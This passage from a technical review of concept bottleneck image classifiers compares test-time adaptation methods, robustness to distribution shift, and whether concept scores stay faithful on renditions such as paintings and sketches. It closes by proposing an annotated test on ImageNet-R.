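| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 66.7 | 84.1 | 82.6 → 84.4 | 89.8 → 85.1 | 81.2 → 84.6 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 51.9 | 55.3 | 51.5 → 53.9 | 72.3 → 70.8 | 52.2 → 54.8 |
| Waterbirds | 61.1 | 54.1 | 32.0 → 60.7 | 45.0 → 61.1 | 46.2 → 62.7 |
| Metashift | 94.7 | 80.4 | 84.5 → 93.7 | 90.5 → 93.8 | 83.7 → 93.9 |
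| Camelyon17 | 84.6 | 93.7 | 89.7 → 91.2 | 95.0 → 92.5 | 91.8 → 93.2 |

Adaptation helped in twelve of the fifteen cases. The gain of "up to 28%" that Choi and colleagues report comes from the post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds, whose accuracy rose by 28.7 percentage points. Waterbirds has two classes, so guessing would get 50% right. The model started at 32% because it had learned to classify the background, and the two classes' backgrounds had been swapped. Adaptation raised its accuracy to 60.7%, just below that of zero-shot classification.

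Concept-based prediction also fell furthest behind prediction from the encoder's vector on Waterbirds. All the trained models were at least 97% accurate on the original backgrounds. When the backgrounds changed, accuracy fell by 43 points for the linear probe, 66 for the post-hoc CBM, and 53 or 54 for the other two concept models. Zero-shot classification started lower, at 82.6%, and fell by 22 points.

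Some of the other datasets show a different pattern. On Metashift, the linear probe lost 17 points, the concept models lost between 7 and 14, and zero-shot classification lost only 1. Under corruption, the learned concepts held up about as well as the probe or better, but the GPT-3 concepts held up worse. These results support Choi and colleagues' conclusion that concept models are not inherently more robust, but not the stronger claim that a bottleneck always makes a classifier more fragile.

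As expected, adaptation brought the concept models' accuracy closer to that of the classifiers that supplied the pseudo-labels. On Waterbirds and Metashift, all three concept models finished within two points of zero-shot classification. On the corrupted photographs and the tissue slides, the model with learned concepts had been more accurate than both classifiers, and adaptation lowered its accuracy by 1.5 to 4.6 points.

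The pseudo-labels can do more harm when the encoder classifies images poorly. Choi and colleagues added heavy noise to the Metashift images, which left zero-shot classification at 70.5% and the linear probe at 83.5%. The post-hoc CBM scored 89.0% before adaptation, but updating its concept vectors and weights lowered this to 67.6%. They had used only mild corruption in the main experiments because stronger corruption made the encoder's pseudo-labels too unreliable to train on.

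They also tried CONDA with the true labels in place of pseudo-labels, as an upper limit. The post-hoc CBM then reached 95.4% on Waterbirds and 97.3% on corrupted CIFAR-100. These figures overstate what better pseudo-labels could achieve, because the model trains on the labels of a batch and then predicts that same batch. On clean CIFAR-100 photographs, the post-hoc CBM got only 66.0%. A more careful way of producing pseudo-labels raised accuracy to 62.8% on Waterbirds and 61.3% on corrupted CIFAR-100.

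As expected from the definitions, moving the concept vectors helped most with corruption and with the tissue slides, where staining and equipment differ between hospitals, and retraining the weights and adding concepts helped most when the background changed. On Waterbirds, moving only the concept vectors reduced accuracy on the worse of the two classes almost to zero unless a strong penalty kept the vectors near their starting point.

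Despite its accuracy on Waterbirds, the adapted model had partly replaced one background shortcut with its opposite. The original concept list had no concepts for the bird itself, and three of the five new ones matched feathers, wings and a beak. But concepts for land also began to count in favour of "waterbird", because waterbirds in the new images always appeared over land. The model could learn similar shortcuts on ImageNet-R, for example by linking white paper to animals that appear mostly in sketches.

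*Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2025) describes a lighter adaptation method. The paper traces a concept model's errors on medical images from a new source to useful concepts that score too low and confusing ones that score too high. A mask amplifies the useful concepts and suppresses the confusing ones, leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

### Neither method on ImageNet-R

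Zeng and colleagues did not test LanCE on ImageNet-R, nor did Choi and colleagues test CONDA on it. CONDA's experiments include no change of artistic style, although *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) lists style variation, corruption and changes of sensor among the shifts that test-time adaptation should handle. The paintings, clip art and sculptures in LanCE's experiments are much closer to ImageNet-R.

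Running LanCE on ImageNet-R would be easy. It would need text vectors for 200 styles and 1,000 classes, and the existing style list covers most of the style words that Hendrycks and colleagues searched for, but not plush toys. Keeping plush toys off the list would give a small test of whether LanCE helps with a style that isn't on it, provided the plush toys in ImageNet-R could be identified. The experiment should include a linear probe with the same penalty.

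CONDA would be harder to run on a model like DCBM. Its first update inverts the covariance matrix of each class's concept scores. DCBM has more concepts than the encoder's vector has coordinates, so its concept scores cannot all vary independently and the matrix has no inverse. Choi and colleagues assume far fewer concepts than coordinates. To use CONDA, DCBM would need a shorter concept list or an approximate inverse.

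If someone solved that, CONDA would probably raise DCBM's accuracy on ImageNet-R substantially. Zero-shot classification and a linear probe score far higher there with a version of the same encoder, though probably under easier scoring, and CONDA would train DCBM to match their predictions. But we would learn little about the concepts from a large gain, since the correct answers would have come from classifiers that don't use concepts. We would learn more if the adapted concept model beat both classifiers on renditions, as the model with GPT-3 concepts did on Waterbirds by 1.6 points.

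## Whether the concepts themselves stay correct

A concept bottleneck model can correctly classify a painting of a dog using concepts that are not in the painting. The prediction still counts as correct in class accuracy, but the concept scores give a false explanation for it.

Prasse and colleagues give an example of this from an ordinary photograph. DCBM correctly classified an ambulance, but its most important concepts included "med", "police", "kit" and "injection", none of which was explicitly visible. The second most important was a stethoscope. CLIP evidently places stethoscopes and ambulances close together, so a stethoscope is useful evidence for the class even when the picture doesn't show a stethoscope. According to Prasse and colleagues, all concept models built on CLIP have spurious correlations like this.

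ImageNet-R apparently has no concept labels, so it can't be used to measure how often a model's concept scores are right on renditions, or which styles cause the most errors. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) lists the ten concept-labelled datasets used most often in 123 papers on concept bottleneck models. CUB comes first, with 72 papers, and ImageNet-R is not on the list.

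### Where the concepts respond

Prasse and colleagues used a test called the grid pointing game to check where DCBM's concepts respond in an image. They placed a test image in a 2×2 grid with three random images from the same dataset and took the five concepts that mattered most for the test image. They then used Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions that most influence a score, to find where in the grid each concept responded. If the response were spread at random, a quarter of it would fall on the test image.

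With the ResNet-50 encoder and SAM2's crops, the share was 65% on Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes, and 34% on the birds in CUB. The strongest response fell on the test image about as often, in 66% and 34% of cases. (The paper's text gives 70% and 50% for this second measure, which disagrees with its table.)

The result for birds is only a little better than chance, but that isn't necessarily a fault because, as Prasse and colleagues point out, bird species share many concepts. If two birds in the grid have hooked beaks, a "hooked beak" concept should respond to both, but the game penalises it for doing so. A wrong concept can also do well. The stethoscope concept would probably respond most strongly to the ambulance if the other three images showed a dog, a violin and a lighthouse. The game tests whether a concept matches one image more than the others, not whether the image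 contains it.

Prasse and colleagues illustrate the game on a single ImageNet-R image. Running it on the whole dataset would require no new labels. All four images in each grid should have the same style, because otherwise a concept could score well by responding to embroidery instead of the embroidered animal.

### Birds with one attribute changed

Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025), in *SUB*, tested more directly whether concept scores match what the image shows. They generated images of birds with one attribute changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. A model that uses the crown in the image should predict yellow. In their example, a concept bottleneck model still predicted a blue crown, and its full list of predicted concepts was identical to the list for an ordinary blue jay.

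Image generators also tend to draw the usual bird despite such requests. Bader and colleagues therefore generated the blue jay alongside a second bird that is easy to draw with a yellow crown, and kept only the blue jay image. Both images started from the same random noise. In the early steps, the method averaged the similar parts of the two images' updates, then gradually let the images separate.

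They made 500 images for each pairing of a species with a new attribute. A second model checked whether the change had worked, and they kept the 50 images for each pairing with the highest confidence scores. After people checked the images further, the dataset had 38,400 images covering 33 species and 32 attributes. People judged 98.9% of the attribute labels correct. In CUB, only 57.5% of the labels on individual photographs matched the species labels that most concept models learn from.

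The table gives results for the 17 changed attributes that are also among the usual 112 CUB concepts. This report calculated the average of the first two columns.

| Concept scorer | New attribute detected (%) | Old attribute correctly absent (%) | Average (%) | Same attributes on CUB photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 40.8 | 51.6 | 46.2 | 95.9 |
| Joint CBM | 34.3 | 54.0 | 44.2 | 96.1 |
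| Separate network for each concept | 0.4 | 100.0 | 50.2 | 78.3 |
| Concept embedding model | 45.7 | 87.2 | 66.5 | 77.9 |
| People | 94.0 | 96.8 | 95.4 | 79.4 |

Bader and colleagues stress that every model detected the new attribute less often than a coin toss would. That comparison is a little harsh, since a model that marks most attributes absent will miss most new ones but also be right about most old ones. The networks trained separately for each concept did almost exactly this. Average accuracy across new and old attributes is a fairer measure, because a coin toss and a model that marks everything absent would both get 50%. The independent and joint CBMs scored below that. They marked the old attribute as present in almost half of the images, as we would expect if they recognised the species and returned its usual attributes.

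When trained on the labels of individual photographs instead of species labels, the independent CBM detected the new attribute less often (32.8% of the time) but correctly left out the old one more often (73.6%). Its average rose to 53.2%, still close to chance. Part of the drop from CUB may have occurred because the models learned from real photographs and SUB's images are synthetic. But Bader and colleagues used only species that a CUB classifier had recognised in all 20 generated test images, so the pictures can't have been very strange.

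They also had CLIP pick one value, or "none", for each attribute, such as crown colour. The ViT-L/14 encoder picked the new value 45.5% of the time and the old value 26.8% of the time. Random choice would pick the old value 9.3% of the time, and people picked it 2.7% of the time. The DCBM and DN-CBM models tested on ImageNet-R also use the ViT-L/14 architecture, but they get their concept vectors from images, not phrases.

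A line drawing of a flamingo presents the same problem as the altered blue jay, because the bird is easy to recognise but its usual colour is missing. If CLIP responds to the drawing as it does to SUB's birds, the score for "pink" will often stay high. The model will then probably predict "flamingo", which is correct under ImageNet-R's labels.

### Leakage

Concept scores can also carry class information unrelated to the concepts they are named for, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a model's only concept is "stripes", and it scores zebras at about 0.95 and tigers at about 0.85. A person would read both scores as "striped", but a classifier can learn to label anything above 0.90 a zebra, even though stripes alone don't distinguish the two animals. If a pencil sketch then lowers a zebra's score to 0.87, the model predicts "tiger". The score still correctly indicates that the animal has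 stripes, but the leaked information has changed.

Leakage explains how a model can be accurate with meaningless concepts. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) used random vectors as the bottleneck. On the photographs in CIFAR-100, accuracy rose with the number of vectors and approached that of a classifier with no bottleneck. Real concept lists of the same length were only marginally more accurate.

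As we have seen, a linear concept model can copy any linear probe if its concepts span the encoder's space. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that a shorter list can be enough. Suppose the encoder's vectors have d coordinates but all lie in a subspace with m dimensions. Each vector can then be written as a = Uz, where U is a fixed matrix and z has m coordinates. Let P be a random matrix with at least m rows, and let σ be a function that can be inverted, such as tanh. The concept scores are

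c = σ(Pa)

and a classifier can recover the original vector from them:

a = U(PU)⁺σ⁻¹(c)

where (PU)⁺ is the pseudoinverse of PU. If vectors with 768 coordinates varied in only 150 dimensions, 150 random concepts would lose nothing. Real encoder vectors fit this description only approximately, but a concept list can evidently be far shorter than the encoder's vector and still hardly restrict the classifier.

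Tapli and colleagues propose computing the concept scores with a small network that has a ReLU in the middle, so that the model no longer reduces to a single matrix. This should make class accuracy depend more on the choice of concepts. But it doesn't make the scores correct, because the network learns to reproduce the scores that a model such as CLIP gives to training photographs, including any that are wrong.

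### Whether the names hold on photographs

Schmalwasser and colleagues call a concept scorer faithful if it predicts the true concepts as well as possible on the images where the model will be used. They measured this on Elements, a synthetic dataset of objects with a known shape, colour and texture. For each scorer, they compared a classifier that learned to predict the class from the scores with one that applied the true rule linking concepts to classes. The second classifier could succeed only if the scores were right.

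| What the concept scorer learned from | Concepts correct (%) | Accuracy, learned classifier (%) | Accuracy, true rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images like the test images, correct labels | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Very different images, correct labels | 77 | 100 | 21 |
| Images like the test images, 25% of labels randomly wrong | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| Images like the test images, labels from CLIP | 56 | 99 | 54 |
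| Images like the test images, labels from Grounding DINO | 85 | 100 | 4 |

The learned classifier was almost perfect in every case, even when the concept scores were useless as inputs to the true rule. The "very different images" were abstract patterns, and a scorer that learned "striped" from them did not reliably recognise striped objects, although the meaning of the word had not changed.

Grounding DINO's results show that concept accuracy can be misleading. Its scorer got 85% of the concepts right, but the true rule got only 4% of the classes right, barely above the 3% expected from guessing. Grounding DINO rarely detected the concepts in these images, but most concepts are absent from any one object, so a scorer can be right most of the time by marking them absent. Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute the failure to the difference between plain geometric shapes and the natural images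 Grounding DINO was trained on, so it may do better on photographs.

Random mistakes in the labels did little harm, even when a quarter of them were wrong. The reason is that a scorer trained on imperfect labels still learns the right concept if

E[(c̃(x) − c*(x)) φ(x)ᵀ] = 0

where c̃(x) is the label it trains on, c*(x) is the true label and φ(x) is the encoder's vector. The condition holds if the mistakes are unrelated to anything the encoder represents. If a labelling model says "boat" whenever it detects water, the mistakes always come with water, and the scorer learns to detect water. Using CLIP to label animals with "brown fur" could go wrong in the same way, if it gave the label to every picture of a bear.

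In these experiments, the learned classifier trained on the same kind of image it was tested on, so it could learn to compensate for wrong concept scores. On ImageNet-R, a classifier trained on photographs can't do this for mistakes that appear only in drawings, so some of these mistakes will lower its class accuracy. But a mistake that is the same in photographs and drawings won't lower class accuracy. If the stethoscope concept wrongly responds to cartoon ambulances as it does to photographed ones, the model will still name both correctly.

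Schmalwasser and colleagues also describe a check that needs no concept labels from the new images. A researcher trains a simple classifier to tell the encoder's vectors for the two sets of images apart. If its error rate is ε, the estimated distance between the sets is

d = 2(1 − 2ε)

which is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it makes no mistakes. On Elements, this distance had a correlation above 0.9 with the concept scorer's errors on new images. A researcher could compute it for ImageNet photographs and each style in ImageNet-R. The classifier might separate drawings from photographs almost perfectly in every case, though, and then the distance would say little about which styles harm the concepts most.

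### When correcting a concept stops helping

If a concept score on a drawing is wrong, a person can correct it by hand. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that in models that allow leakage by design, these corrections help less under a distribution shift.

In the original concept bottleneck model, correcting a concept sets its score to 1 or 0. Once a person has corrected every concept, the classifier receives the same input for a shifted image as for an ordinary one with the same concepts, so its accuracy is the same too. This model does poorly if the concept list leaves out something that matters for the class. Concept embedding models avoid this by representing each concept with a vector that can carry extra information from the image:

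v = p v⁺(x) + (1 − p) v⁻(x)

Here p is the predicted probability that the concept is present, and v⁺(x) and v⁻(x) are vectors for its presence and absence, both of which depend on the image x. Correcting the concept changes p to 1, which leaves v⁺(x), and this vector still contains the extra information. Under a shift, that information may be unlike anything the classifier learned from. Even after every concept had been corrected, the vectors for noisy bird photographs differed from those for clean ones, and the model was much less accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning.

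They argue that a corrected model should be at least as accurate as the best possible guess from the corrected concepts alone. Their own model, MixCEM, tries to achieve this by splitting each concept's vector into a fixed part and a part that depends on the image:

v⁺(x) = g⁺ + (1 − H(p)) r⁺(x)

The vector for absence has the same form. H(p) measures how uncertain the concept prediction is. It is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and rises to 1 when p is 0.5. At p = 0.95, H is about 0.29, so 71% of the image-dependent part remains, compared with 3% at p = 0.6. Predictions are usually less certain on shifted images, so the model relies more on the fixed part. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that MixCEM was significantly more accurate than strong alternatives on both ordinary and shifted images, with and without corrections.

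This may protect the model less on renditions than on noisy photographs. Noise makes the concept predictions uncertain, but a bronze zebra might get a confident but wrong score for "black and white". The model would then keep relying on the image-dependent part when that part was least reliable.

DCBM's concept scores would be hard to correct. They have no fixed value for "present", so a person would have to decide what number to enter. One correction might also change very little, because the other 2,047 scores would still carry most of the same information about the image.

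### Small changes to generated images

Zhang and colleagues measured how stable a concept model's answers are when an image changes in a controlled way. They used image generators that turn a list of numbers into a layer of named concepts, and then into a picture. A *geometric* change adds a little noise to the numbers, which alters the picture gradually. A *semantic* change reverses some of the concepts, for example by switching a wing colour off. The table gives the percentage of images on which each model changed its answer. The bird images had 15 concepts, and RIVAL-10, a set of ten everyday classes, had 18.

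| Change | Birds, standard classifier | Birds, CBM | RIVAL-10, standard classifier | RIVAL-10, CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, size 0.05 | 27.1 | 31.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Geometric, size 0.3 | 74.6 | 76.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Geometric, size 0.8 | 92.6 | 93.2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Semantic, 1 concept | 42.7 | 45.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Semantic, 5 concepts | 77.7 | 80.1 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Semantic, 10 concepts | 90.0 | 90.4 | 6.22 | 6.13 |

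Zhang and colleagues made nine comparisons on birds, six of which are in the table. All nine differences were statistically significant individually, but only the difference for five reversed concepts remained significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.032). The tests compared five random samples of 200 images, not newly trained models, so they don't show whether the difference would remain after retraining.

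A changed answer can be correct in this experiment, because reversing five of a bird's 15 concepts may well make it closer to another species. The smallest geometric change is easier to interpret. It altered an average of only 0.4 concepts per image, but the concept model changed its answer for 31% of the birds. How often the model changed its answer depended more consistently on how far its concept scores had moved than on how many concepts had actually changed.

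The comparison came out differently when the everyday classes were harder to tell apart. After Zhang and colleagues added five similar classes to RIVAL-10, a geometric change of size 0.3 altered the standard classifier's answer for 10.1% of images and the concept model's for 6.9%. So a bottleneck can make answers more or less stable, depending on the classes. None of these changes turns a photograph into a painting or a toy, and Zhang and colleagues tested only generated images on which both models agreed before the change.

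### A test with concept labels on renditions

None of these studies measured concept scores on artwork. A few thousand labelled images would be enough. A researcher could choose 20 ImageNet-R classes and six styles, such as paintings, cartoons, sketches, sculptures, embroidery and toys, and take ten images of each class in each style, then add 400 ImageNet photographs of the same classes to these 1,200 renditions. Some classes may not have ten images in every style.

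Annotators would mark each of 30 concepts as visible, not visible or impossible to tell. They would have to judge what the picture shows, so an uncoloured flamingo would not count as pink. Copying one set of labels to every image of a class would not show whether the concepts are correct for each image. With three annotators per image, the job would take 144,000 judgements. Skirzyński and colleagues point out that the cost of labelling grows in proportion to the number of concepts, which is a reason to keep the list short. CUB's 312 attributes on 11,788 photographs come to about 3.7 million labels.

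A model with written concepts would be the easiest to test first. DCBM's automatic concept names are unreliable, so annotators would have to look at the crops behind each concept and decide whether the picture contains the same thing.

The researcher would choose a threshold for each concept on separate photographs and use the same threshold for the renditions. The main result for each style would be the average of the share of visible concepts the model detects and the share of absent concepts it correctly marks absent. Plain accuracy would reward a model for marking every concept absent, as it did on Elements. A second measure would be how often a rendition with the concept scores higher than one without it. If this stayed high while the main result fell, the style would have shifted all the scores by a similar amount without destroying the information in them.

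With 200 renditions per style, the standard error on each rate would be up to 5 points for a concept visible in half of them. That is too imprecise to rank individual concepts but precise enough to detect a large failure, such as a model recognizing "brown fur" on toys but not on embroidery.

The most informative images would be those that lack a concept their class usually has, such as uncoloured flamingos and bronze zebras. The researcher could build a baseline that lists the usual concepts for the model's predicted class. This baseline would be right about most renditions but wrong about all the unusual ones. If the concept model did no better on the unusual images, its concept scores would add no information about the picture beyond the predicted class.

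A random-concept control would test whether the concepts help classification. The researcher would replace the concept vectors with the same number of random ones, retrain the classifier on the same photographs, and compare class accuracy on renditions. The concept list should be short, for the reasons given earlier, and testing several random sets would show how much the result varies by chance. If the real concepts reached 55% and the random ones 54%, the concept scores might still be good explanations, but they would not be the reason the model recognised renditions. If the real concepts led by 10 points and their scores were also right on the unusual images, that would be good evidence for the original argument that concepts make a classifier robust.

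A first test could use synthetic images. Skirzyński and colleagues built a program that draws 7,680 different robots from nine body parts, with every concept known. Extending it to draw the same robot as a sketch, a painting and a realistic image would provide the matched pairs that ImageNet-R lacks, although good results on robots would not guarantee good results on animals.

With these labels, a researcher could also test corrections on real artwork. For an embroidered zebra, they would replace each wrong concept score with the typical score from photographs where annotators had given the same answer, then check whether the model's class prediction improved. If the model were still less accurate on embroidery than on photographs after every concept was corrected, either leaked information would be interfering or the concepts visible in the embroidery would not be enough to identify the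 animal. Giving only the annotators' labels to a simple classifier would help distinguish these two explanations.
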